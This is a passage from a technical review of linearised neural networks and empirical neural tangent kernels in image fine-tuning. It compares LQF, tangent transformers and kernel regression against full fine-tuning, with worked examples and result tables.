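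Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the change through ordinary training on natural labels. They mainly used ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their kernel distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two kernel matrices:

distance = 1 − tr(K₁K₂) / √(tr(K₁²) · tr(K₂²))

This distance ignores the overall size of the kernel, whereas the trace that Nikolaou and colleagues used measures only size. In the toy example f = a·b·x², training doubled the kernel, so the trace doubled but the distance is zero. In the four-weight example, pretraining changed the kernel's two coefficients from (2, 2) to (18, 2). For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the trace rises fivefold and the distance is 0.22. Neither measurement is enough to show that a kernel has not changed.

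In Fort and colleagues' networks, the kernel changed very fast in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then at a slow, steady rate. The same pattern appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so the usual cuts in learning rate late in training did not cause it. At various points in training, they also made two copies of a network and trained each on the data in a different random order. Copies made at the start reached separate solutions, with a region of high error on the straight line between their weights. When the copies were made after two or three epochs, this region almost disappeared. The kernel's change slowed at about the same time.

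Fort and colleagues trained the real network up to a chosen epoch, linearised it there and then trained the linear model, to find out when the kernel becomes useful. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of linearising at the random start. Linearising between epochs 30 and 90 essentially matched the error of full training, which took 200 epochs.

The comparison slightly favours the linear model, because its training was stopped at the point of lowest test error. The linear model also starts from the outputs of a network that has already trained for some time, so not all of the improvement comes from the new gradient features. Even so, the linear training was the same in every case, and only the starting point differed. Most of the accuracy loss in a linear model built at a random start is therefore due to freezing the network before it has learned anything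 from the data.

Learning rate does not explain the loss either. Fort and colleagues continued training the real network from the same points at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. The network still beat the linear model if they lowered the rate within the first few epochs, but the difference disappeared if they lowered it later. After the early phase, a network can therefore train almost as its linearised model does if the learning rate is low.

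In a wide residual network, however, the benefit of linearising later in training was limited to the linear model. Its error fell, but its weights worked only in the linear approximation, and putting them back into the real network did not improve that network's accuracy.

Like a pretrained network, a network linearised at epoch 30 has gradient features that already reflect data. But it has learned from the same images and labels that the linear model then fits, whereas fine-tuning uses a new task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect a kernel taken late in training to suit new tasks whose labels resemble the old ones, because training mainly increases the kernel's alignment with the old target. Neither they nor Fort and colleagues changed the task between training the network and fitting the linear model.

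## Image classification with the linearised model trained directly

Since 2019, several groups have linearised image networks at their pretrained weights and trained the linear model on new tasks. Their experiments can show how accurate the linear model is, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning is close to linear.

### Training without storing gradients

The linearised model's prediction for an image depends on the product of the image's gradient features and the weight change v. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network that many of these studies use, has about 25 million weights, so the gradient features of one image for one output class take up about 100 megabytes. For 10,000 images and 100 classes, they would take up about 100 terabytes.

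Fortunately, one can calculate the product without calculating the gradient features. It is the rate at which the output changes as the weights start to move in the direction v:

∇f(x; w₀) · v = d/dr f(x; w₀ + r·v) at r = 0

This is a Jacobian-vector product, where the Jacobian is the table of gradient features for all the outputs. The chain rule gives it in one forward pass, in which each layer passes on two signals: its activations z and their rate of change ż. Mu and colleagues work out the rules for convolutional networks. For a layer with weights W, bias b and changes ΔW and Δb, they are

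h = Wz + b

ḣ = ΔW·z + Δb + W·ż

The first two terms of ḣ come from the changes to this layer's own weights, and W·ż adds the effect of changes in earlier layers, so ż is zero at the first trainable layer. A ReLU leaves ż unchanged where its input is positive and sets ż to zero where its input is negative. At the output, the sum of the two signals is the linearised model's prediction.

The toy function f = a·b·x² can be written as two layers. The first multiplies x² by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. With a = b = 2, x = 1 and a change of 0.1 in each weight, the signals are as follows.

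| Layer | Ordinary signal | Rate-of-change signal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 |
| Multiply by a | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Multiply by b | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.1 × 2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |

The prediction is 4 + 0.4 = 4.4, the same as the Taylor formula gave earlier. Training uses ordinary backpropagation through the second signal to compute the gradient with respect to each layer's ΔW and Δb. The pretrained weights W never change.

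According to Mu and colleagues, this takes about twice as many linear operations as fine-tuning the same layers, and it needs memory for a second copy of the weights. If only the top layer trains, ż is zero when it reaches that layer, so the term W·ż drops out and training takes the same resources as fine-tuning.

Transformers need further rules, because attention multiplies several signals that all depend on the weights. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* derives them for attention, layer normalisation and the GELU activation function. In its timings with one image at a time, linearisation raised the training time per image from 0.147 to 0.204 seconds and the classification time from 0.021 to 0.065 seconds. The increase in classification time is larger than expected from the operation count.

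Maddox and colleagues solve for one coefficient per training example instead. They use conjugate gradients, a method that solves a linear system by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the kernel matrix K. Each multiplication can be done with three backward passes through the network, without storing K. For a network with about 800,000 weights and 100,000 training examples, this produced predictions and their uncertainties in under five minutes on one GPU.

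### Linearising only the top layers

Mu and colleagues froze the lower layers of a convolutional network and linearised only the top ones. They first trained a linear probe on the new task to get a suitable output layer, then trained a model that combines the probe with the gradient features of the top layers. They used the NTK parametrisation for those layers.

The table compares this model with a probe and with fine-tuning of the same top layer or block. BiGAN is a generative model that learns from images without labels, and the jigsaw task is to put the shuffled pieces of an image back in order. Scores are mean average precision for VOC07 and COCO, whose photographs can each contain several kinds of object, and accuracy for the rest.

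| Pretraining | New task | Linear probe | Probe plus gradient features | Fine-tuning the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGAN on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 62.87 | 70.51 | 71.78 |
| BiGAN on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 34.30 | 39.37 | 41.05 |
| Jigsaw on ImageNet | VOC07 | 57.83 | 61.70 | 67.88 |
| Jigsaw on ImageNet | COCO | 42.10 | 45.62 | 52.66 |
| ImageNet labels | VOC07 | 83.59 | 84.95 | 84.14 |
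| ImageNet labels | COCO | 62.98 | 66.45 | 63.43 |

On CIFAR-10, the linear model's gain over the probe was 86% of the gain from fine-tuning. After jigsaw pretraining, it was only 33% to 39%. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the pretraining task is to the new one, since putting image pieces in order has little to do with naming objects.

After pretraining on ImageNet labels, the linear model beat fine-tuning by 3 points on COCO. Fine-tuning beat the probe by less than half a point there, which suggests that fine-tuning was poorly tuned. Mu and colleagues tried two optimisers for fine-tuning, but only one initial learning rate.

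The extra accuracy comes from pretraining, not just from having more weights to train. When Mu and colleagues computed the gradient features from randomly initialised weights, the combined model scored 62.83% on CIFAR-10, the same as the probe.

Fine-tuning only the top layer is a weak baseline, however, because it leaves fixed most of what full fine-tuning can change. Fine-tuning's advantage over the linear model grew as more of the BiGAN network was trained.

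| Layers trained | Linear model | Fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top layer | 70.51% | 71.78% | 1.3 |
| Top two | 70.78% | 73.18% | 2.4 |
| Top three | 71.37% | 74.30% | 2.9 |
| All layers | 72.65% | 77.25% | 4.6 |

The last row is from Maddox and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with gradient features from the whole network. They suspect that the linear model falls short because they fitted it approximately. But the gap had already widened in Mu and colleagues' experiments, which trained the model differently. Most of the benefit from the lower layers seems to require their features to change.

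Maddox and colleagues also adapted networks trained on CIFAR-10 to STL10, a dataset with nearly the same classes. The linearised model did somewhat better than the unadapted network. A version without the starting output f(x; w₀) did not quite match the unadapted network, so the starting output matters when the old and new tasks are this similar.

On a small regression task, predicting how far a photograph of a face has been rotated, the linearised model did better than the alternatives, including retraining the whole network, at every number of training examples. Its lead was slight when there were many examples.

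### Changing the recipe to suit a linear model

In Achille and colleagues' experiments, a fully linearised ResNet-50 trained in the usual way performed only slightly better than a linear probe. LQF keeps the linear model but changes the loss, the activation function and the optimiser.

Cross-entropy loss converts the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. A real network's normalisation layers keep its outputs in a moderate range, but the linearised model adds a dot product over tens of millions of weights, which can easily become very large. One class then has a probability close to 1, the gradient almost vanishes and training becomes unstable. Achille and colleagues saw that when this happened, only the last layer trained effectively, so the model was little more than a linear probe.

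LQF uses squared error instead, with a target of 15 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient is proportional to the error, so it does not vanish while the outputs are wrong.

Squared error also keeps the curvature of the loss constant. The curvature of cross-entropy with respect to an output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A linearised model trained with cross-entropy therefore has fixed gradient features, but the curvature of its loss changes during training.

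The activation function matters because a ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs. Suppose a unit's input is −0.1 and the weight changes raise it by 0.4. The real ReLU would then output 0.3, but the linearised ReLU still outputs 0 because it uses the slope at the starting point. In the linear model, the unit therefore stays off for that image throughout training, and no gradient passes through it. Leaky-ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, which lets some gradient through.

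Achille and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in an ImageNet-pretrained network with Leaky-ReLUs and trained it on ImageNet for one more epoch. They saw no major difference when they instead pretrained a network with Leaky-ReLUs from scratch.

The change to the optimiser addresses slow convergence. Convergence is slow when the loss has a high condition number, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest, because steep directions limit the learning rate and so slow progress along shallow ones. Achille and colleagues measured a condition number of 1,482 before non-linear fine-tuning and 180 at the end, so ordinary training moved the network to where the loss was easier to minimise.

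In the linearised model with squared loss, the condition number stays at its starting value. With the best fixed learning rate, gradient descent takes about 3,400 steps to cut the part of the error that shrinks slowest by a factor of 100 when the condition number is 1,482, and about 410 steps when it is 180.

Preconditioning multiplies each update by an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix, so that all directions converge at a similar speed. The full matrix is far too large to use, since a single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and therefore a curvature matrix with a trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it by the Kronecker product of two matrices with a million entries each, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Because the curvature is constant in LQF, K-FAC only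 has to compute these matrices once.

Preconditioning also makes the learning rate easier to choose. If the approximation were perfect, a rate of 1 would reach the minimum in one step. Achille and colleagues used the more cautious value of 0.1 and found that it worked consistently on all their datasets.

The ablation undid one change at a time. Going back to cross-entropy raised the error most, followed by removing K-FAC. Leaky-ReLU also helped on most datasets, but less. In principle, plain gradient descent should reach the same minimum as K-FAC, so the benefit of K-FAC implies that the plain runs ended before converging. K-FAC is not essential, since the full LQF model did about as well with Adam instead.

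### How close LQF comes to fine-tuning

Achille and colleagues tested ten datasets. The table gives test error in per cent, so lower is better. "Unmodified linear" is their implementation of Mu and colleagues' method, without the three changes.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LQF | Unmodified linear | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 14.1 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| Chest X-Ray | 4.6 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
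| Malaria Cells | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| MIT-67 (indoor scenes) | 20.5 | 20.7 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 7.1 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 14.5 | 34.5 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 47.3 |
| Average | 11.4 | 15.8 | 20.0 | 22.0 |

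LQF closes 58% of the average gap between the probe and full fine-tuning, while the unmodified linear model closes 18%.

Achille and colleagues describe LQF's accuracy as comparable to fine-tuning on most tasks. LQF is within half a percentage point of fine-tuning on four of the ten datasets (Caltech-256, MIT-67, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers) and better on Stanford Dogs. On the other five, its error is 0.9 to 20 percentage points higher. The median increase in error relative to fine-tuning is 12%, but this is the midpoint between 3% on one dataset and 22% on another.

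Some of the matches are also weak evidence. On Oxford Pets the probe is only 1 point worse than full fine-tuning, so any sensible method would come close. On Stanford Dogs the probe beats every other method, probably because the dataset takes its photographs from ImageNet. Oxford Flowers is the strongest case for LQF, which halves the probe's error and equals full fine-tuning, although the dataset has only 1,020 training images.

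The comparison with fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of linearisation, because the fine-tuned networks also used cross-entropy, ReLU and no preconditioning. Cross-entropy probably did them little harm on the full datasets, since *Supplementary Material for LQF* reports that it does as well as squared loss or better for non-linear fine-tuning with many examples.

The limited tuning is a bigger concern. For the main table, Achille and colleagues tried two learning rates, two strengths of weight decay and three kinds of data augmentation for every method. In a separate, wider search on a subset of the datasets, the best learning rate for fine-tuning, adjusted for batch size and momentum, varied by orders of magnitude between tasks, while one value was nearly optimal for LQF on most tasks. Trying only two learning rates is therefore likely to find a good one for LQF but may miss the best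 one for fine-tuning, in which case the true gap is larger than the table shows.

The benefit of the three changes is also smaller with Adam on some datasets. On Chest X-Ray, the unmodified linear model's error fell from 9.5% to 6.1%, below LQF's 6.6%. On Stanford Cars, LQF still had a much lower error, at 24.0% against 37.0%.

### Tasks far from ImageNet

The largest gaps are on Aircraft and Cars, where LQF has two to three times the error of full fine-tuning. These datasets require identifying the exact model of an aircraft or car. ImageNet has a single class for airliners, so training on it puts little pressure on a network to distinguish one airliner from another.

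One explanation for the failure is that the linearised model's gradient features are fixed at the ImageNet weights. If these features barely distinguish two airliners, the model needs very large weight changes to separate them, and the differences it relies on may be mostly noise. Full fine-tuning can make the features more sensitive. Achille and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the first-order approximation, which keeps the model close to its ImageNet starting point. That explanation is less direct, because the linearised model is itself a classifier and its accuracy does not depend on how well it approximates the real network.

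Distance from ImageNet does not fully explain the gap between LQF and fine-tuning. Chest X-rays and malaria blood-cell images look even less like ImageNet photographs, yet LQF's error is only 2.5 points above fine-tuning's on the X-rays and 0.9 points above on the blood cells. Both methods have low error on these tasks, however, and LQF still makes 54% more errors than fine-tuning on the X-rays and 28% more on the blood cells.

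Changing the architecture helps on the difficult datasets. ResNet-50 normally averages each of its final features over all positions in the image. Bilinear pooling replaces these averages with the square root of the features' covariance matrix, which records which features tend to occur together. Achille and colleagues linearised this operation too and compared the results, again as test errors.

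| Dataset | LQF | LQF with bilinear pooling | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with bilinear pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 24.0 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 17.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 34.5 | 29.2 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 27.1 | 16.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

With bilinear pooling, LQF matches full fine-tuning on birds and closes more than half of the gap on cars, but its error on aircraft is still almost twice that of full fine-tuning. So the pretrained network already contained some of the information that the linear model lacked, but average pooling had removed it. Bilinear pooling did little for full fine-tuning on aircraft and cars, presumably because training could change the features to make up for the averaging.

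### Small and growing datasets

With a few training images per class, LQF beat full fine-tuning on average, except on Aircraft. Achille and colleagues suggest that non-linear networks memorise small datasets by fitting accidental patterns, whereas the linear model has a single best solution close to the pretrained weights.

Part of LQF's lead may come from its squared loss rather than its linearity, since the fine-tuned networks used cross-entropy. In the supplement's few-shot tests, squared loss tended to beat cross-entropy for non-linear fine-tuning as well.

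Having a single best solution is more clearly useful when data arrive in batches. Achille and colleagues added images from MIT-67 in stages and continued training from the previous weights each time. The non-linear network ended up performing much worse than one retrained from scratch at every stage, while LQF stayed close to it. In the supplement, changing the loss, activation function or preconditioning made little difference compared with the gap between the linear and non-linear models, so this is one of the few results that seem to come from linearity itself.

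*DLCFT* (Shon, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to continual learning, in which the model no longer has access to earlier data. It summarised the loss on the old data by its curvature matrix and penalised moving away from the old solution in directions where that loss rises steeply. For a linearised model with squared loss, the summary would be exact if one could store the full matrix.

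One study split CIFAR-100 into 100 batches of 500 images and trained a ResNet-18 on them in turn. The linearised version reached 80.07% accuracy, compared with 73.18% for a non-linear network with the same type of penalty and 83.57% for training on all the data at once. A more accurate approximation of the curvature raised the linear model's accuracy by 4 percentage points but made no difference to the non-linear one. The comparison changes both the loss and the linearity, so it cannot separate their effects.

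Achille and colleagues also tested their formula for the influence of each training image by removing images and retraining. The formula ranked flowers from easily confused species among the most informative images and near-duplicates as the least informative. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the images ranked most informative.

### Vision transformers

The tangent transformer experiments used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The study linearised either the last attention block or the last seven, and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning of the same blocks. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

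| Dataset | Linear probe | Linearised, 1 block | Fine-tuned, 1 block | Linearised, 7 blocks | Fine-tuned, 7 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| MIT-67 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 86.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 94.0 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 90.7 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 84.8 |
| CUB-200 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 58.2 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 77.7 |
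| Stanford Cars | 57.4 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 75.6 |
| Average | 81.6 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.5 |

The linearised models average 0.7 to 1 point below fine-tuning, which the study calls "highly comparable", but this average combines two very different groups of datasets. On the first five datasets, the linearised models were slightly better than fine-tuning, but the probe was also within 1.6 points of the best linearised model. On Aircraft, fine-tuning seven blocks scored 15.5 points higher than the better of the two linearised models.

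The fine-tuned networks could probably have been more accurate. On all of the first five datasets, fine-tuning seven blocks gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning one, a sign of overfitting or poor tuning. The experiments also used no data augmentation. Achille and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, a much smaller network, reached 85.5% on Aircraft and 90.4% on Cars, well above any result in this table.

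The study found that resetting the last block to random weights before linearising it improved average accuracy by 1.5 points. It attributes this to the last block's features being too specialised for ImageNet. According to its list of best settings, the linearised one-block results use a reset block on six of the seven datasets, so the block's gradient features in those cases come from random weights applied to pretrained activations.

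As with LQF, the choice of loss matters. A rescaled squared loss with a target of 15 for the correct class worked best, beating cross-entropy by 1.5 points on average and ordinary squared loss by 9. Squared loss is therefore better than cross-entropy for a linear model only if its targets are suitably scaled.

The pretraining method made an even larger difference. On MIT-67, the linearised model reached 75.4% after pretraining to fill in hidden parts of images, 89.3% after training on ImageNet labels, and 91.8% after CLIP pretraining followed by training on ImageNet labels. The study did not fine-tune ordinary networks from the same starting points, so we cannot tell whether linear models are more sensitive to pretraining than non-linear ones.

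Linearity helps most clearly when separately trained models are combined. If two linearised models start from the same weights, averaging their weight changes gives exactly the average of their outputs. When the study split each dataset into ten parts, trained a model on each and averaged the weights, the linearised models reached an average accuracy of 81.3% and the ordinary ones 72.2%. The difference was largest on Cars, at 58.4% against 19.8%. With 50 parts, the average accuracies were 75.7% and 62.2%.

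The study also trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model by clipping gradients and adding noise. At the strictest privacy setting on CUB-200, with the whole last block trained, the linearised model reached 46.3% accuracy and ordinary fine-tuning reached 11.0%. A probe reached 44.9%, so the linearised model's advantage over fine-tuning came mostly from avoiding the damage that noise does to non-linear training.

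### Linear models for merging tasks

By 2026 researchers were mainly interested in linearised fine-tuning as a way to make models easier to combine. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists LQF among earlier methods for efficient and stable fine-tuning, and describes the linearised regime as now central to task arithmetic. Task arithmetic means fine-tuning copies of one pretrained network on different tasks and adding the weight changes together to get a single network that can do all of them.

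Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, report results for CLIP's image encoder on eight classification tasks. With ViT-B/32, the smaller of two encoders, simply adding the weight changes gave an average accuracy of 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.4% after linearised fine-tuning. Choosing the best scale for the sum raised these to 73.5% and 78.9%.

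Networks fully fine-tuned on one task each averaged 92.8% accuracy. Linearised models averaged about 88%, estimated by dividing their merged accuracy by the ratio of merged to pre-merging accuracy. With the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning averaged 95.8% and the linearised models about 93%. The linearised models are 3 to 5 points less accurate on single tasks but much easier to merge.

Sommariva and colleagues try to get both advantages by training an ordinary network alongside a linearised one. The ordinary network learns the task while also matching the linearised network's last hidden activations. Both networks have a penalty on weight changes that would alter their outputs on unrelated images. Adding the weight changes of the ordinary networks gave 88.3% with ViT-B/32.

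The ordinary network also outperformed the linearised network it learned from. With T5, a text model, the ordinary network was more accurate on all six language tasks before merging, which the researchers attribute to the limited expressivity of linear models. Training with this method takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory. The method adds no overhead when the network is in use, whereas a linearised network needs about twice the computation.

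### What the older scores are worth now

The error rates in the LQF table no longer reflect what image classifiers can do. The next table compares the ResNet-50 results from 2020, converted to accuracy, with the ViT-L/16 results from 2023. The two studies differed in training details such as data augmentation, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, full fine-tuning | ResNet-50, LQF | ViT-L/16, linear probe | ViT-L/16, better of the linearised models |
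|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| MIT-67 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.3 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 86.2 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.9 |
| CUB-200 | 80.4 | 76.0 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 85.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 62.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 90.4 | 72.9 | 57.4 | 71.3 |

On the first five datasets, a plain probe on the newer network beats full fine-tuning of the older one, so the choice of pretrained network matters more than the choice between linear and non-linear training. The half-point gap between LQF and fine-tuning on Caltech-256 is small compared with the 10 points that a better pretrained network adds.

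The pattern is reversed on Aircraft and Cars, where the linearised ViT-L/16 is no better than LQF on a ResNet-50, although the transformer is larger and was pretrained on more data. The fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 is 19 to 23 points ahead of the linearised ViT-L/16.

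## What the kernel of a pretrained image network shows

The LQF study found that a linearised model's performance depends partly on the training method. Kernel regression avoids this problem because it solves directly for the best linear model under squared loss. Wei and colleagues used it on residual networks pretrained on ImageNet, so their scores are better evidence of how much useful information the gradient features contain.

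### Computing the kernel

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the gradient features of a single output for the 60,000 training and test images of CIFAR-10 would take up about 2.7 TB in single precision. The researchers' code, *Empirical NTKs in PyTorch* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022), avoids storing them all at once. It computes the matrix of every image's derivatives for a chunk of 1.9 million weights, multiplies it by its transpose and adds the result to a running total. This works because the kernel is a sum over weights. The computation took 43 minutes on a machine with four A100 GPUs and 755 GB of memory.

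The number of classes creates a larger problem. A classifier has one output, or logit, per class, and each logit has its own gradient features. With 50,000 training images and 10 classes, the kernel matrix is 500,000 by 500,000 and takes up about 1 TB in single precision. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, give its size in double precision as over 1.8 TB.

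Wei and colleagues instead compute the kernel of one logit and use it for every class. The matrix is then 50,000 by 50,000 and takes about 10 GB. For Food-101, which has 101 classes and 75,750 training images, this reduces the matrix from 234 TB to 23 GB.

The shortcut relies only on the new head being random, so it also works for a pretrained network. Logit i is vᵢ · φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of last-layer activations and vᵢ holds the output weights for class i. The weights vᵢ affect only logit i, so they add nothing to the similarity between different logits. The earlier layers add vᵢᵀMvⱼ to the similarity between logits i and j, where the matrix M depends on the two images but not on the classes. Since vᵢ and vⱼ are independent with mean zero when i and j differ, this product then averages to zero. When i and j are the same, it averages to the same number for every class. On average,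 the full kernel therefore consists of ten identical blocks with zeros everywhere else, and regression splits into ten separate problems with the same kernel.

The kernel of a particular head differs from this average. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the entries linking different classes are far from zero in most practical networks. They proved that the relative error of a similar shortcut, which sums the logits instead of picking one, shrinks as 1/√n with width n, but their proof covers only randomly initialised networks. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring the value of individual training examples, cites evidence that this shortcut also works at pretrained weights.

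The shortcut also changes the model slightly. In linearised fine-tuning, all the classes share a single weight change, whereas the shortcut in effect gives each class its own. This probably does not make the kernel less accurate. When Mohamadi and colleagues ran kernel regression on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their smaller kernel almost always had higher test accuracy than the full one.

### How close the kernel comes to fine-tuning

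Wei and colleagues compared three methods on four tasks: full fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent, regression on the empirical NTK, and linear regression on the last-layer activations (a form of linear probe). The table gives test error in per cent. The last column gives the kernel's improvement over last-layer regression as a share of fine-tuning's improvement over it.

| Task and network | Full fine-tuning | Empirical NTK | Last layer | Share of the gap closed |
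|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 33.9 | 83% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 66% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 67% |

The gradient features therefore contain most of the information that fine-tuning uses on these tasks, though the kernel still makes between 19% and 56% more errors than fine-tuning. On the same flowers dataset, the unmodified linear ResNet-50 in the LQF study closed only 5% of the gap, with half as many training images. Much of that model's poor performance probably came from its training.

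None of the four tasks resembles the aircraft and car datasets on which LQF did worst, so the results may not extend to tasks that depend on distinctions a network does not learn from ImageNet.

The scores do not show that fine-tuning follows the kernel. Wei and colleagues call the kernel a "reasonable proxy" for understanding fine-tuning, but leave open how the kernel changes during training.

### Eigenvalue decay and alignment

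Comparing these networks' kernels before and after pretraining shows what pretraining changes. The comparison covers how closely the labels align with each kernel and how fast each kernel's eigenvalues fall from the largest to the smallest (eigenvalue decay).

The theory behind the comparison gives the share of each direction that kernel regression learns. With N training examples and no ridge penalty, it learns a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the labels' component along a direction with eigenvalue λᵢ. The number κ takes whatever value makes the shares add up to N. Two examples are therefore enough to learn two directions' worth of the labels. If the eigenvalues decay fast, almost all of this goes to the top two directions, and if they decay slowly, it is spread over more of them. The expected squared test error is approximately

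Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − shareᵢ)² ÷ (1 − (1/N) Σᵢ shareᵢ²),

where pᵢ is the fraction of the labels' variance that lies along direction i.

Suppose there are two training examples and four directions. The eigenvalues below make κ equal to 1 for both kernels.

| Direction | Random kernel: eigenvalue | Share learned | Label variance | Pretrained kernel: eigenvalue | Share learned | Label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
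| 1 | 9 | 90% | 40% | 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 30% | 1.5 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% | 0.67 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 10% | 10% | 0.33 | 25% | 0% |

The formula gives a test error of 0.90 for the random kernel and 0.17 for the pretrained one, where predicting zero would score 1. The pretrained kernel has the lower error even though it learns less of the top two directions, because nearly all of the label variance is in its first direction. A kernel with the random kernel's eigenvalues and the pretrained kernel's alignment would have an error of 0.05, so the slower decay of the pretrained kernel's eigenvalues increases its error.

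Wei and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels decayed more slowly than those of the random kernels, consistently across datasets and models, whereas one might expect pretraining to concentrate most of the variation in a few directions. The pretrained kernels generalised better because their alignment was better.

To measure this, the researchers modelled the i-th eigenvalue as proportional to i^(−1−γ) and the square of the target function's coefficient in that direction as proportional to i^(−δ). A larger γ means faster decay, and a larger δ means better alignment. The label variance in direction i is the eigenvalue times the squared coefficient, so it falls as i^(−1−γ−δ). With N examples, regression learns roughly the first N directions, and the variance in the remaining ones is proportional to N^(−α), where α = γ + δ. As N grows, the squared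 test error should fall at this rate.

| Task and network | Starting weights | γ (decay) | δ (alignment) | Predicted α | Measured α | Fall in squared error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 | 32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 13% |
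| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Pretrained | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 | 31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Random | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 25% |

The last column follows from the measured α. On CIFAR-100, the random kernel hardly improves with more data, while ten times as much data cuts the pretrained kernel's squared error by a quarter. The benefit of pretraining is much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the random kernel already improves quickly with more data.

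The gap between trained and random kernels can be even larger outside image classification. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) reports an error of 2.11 K for a network that predicts each material's critical temperature. Regression on the trained network's kernel had an error of 2.24 K, compared with 21.7 K for the kernel at random initialisation. The trained kernel came from a network trained on the same task, so the result does not show how well a kernel transfers to a new task.

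### Forecasting the kernel's test error

The formula for the test error needs quantities that nobody can observe, such as the true alignment. Wei and colleagues tested whether the training set alone is enough for a forecast, using generalised cross-validation (GCV), a method that Craven and Wahba published in 1978. The training error on its own is a poor guide, since regression with a small penalty can fit the training labels almost perfectly. GCV corrects it:

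GCV = training error ÷ [average of σ/(σ + λᵢ)]²

Here σ is the strength of the ridge penalty and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the training kernel matrix. Each σ/(σ + λᵢ) is the fraction of the labels' component along the i-th eigenvector that the regression leaves unfitted. When the model fits the training data more closely, the average of these fractions is smaller and the correction is larger.

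The earlier kernel matrix K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has eigenvalues 3 and 1. With labels (1, 0) and σ = 1, the unfitted fractions are 1/4 and 1/2, which average 0.375. The mean squared training error is 0.078, and dividing it by 0.375² gives a forecast of 0.56.

We can check this by leaving out one example at a time. A model trained only on the second example predicts 0 for the first, whose label is 1. A model trained only on the first predicts 0.33 for the second, whose label is 0. The mean of the two squared errors is also 0.56. The match is exact here because the two examples have symmetrical roles. In general, GCV only approximates the leave-one-out error, because it applies the same average correction to every example.

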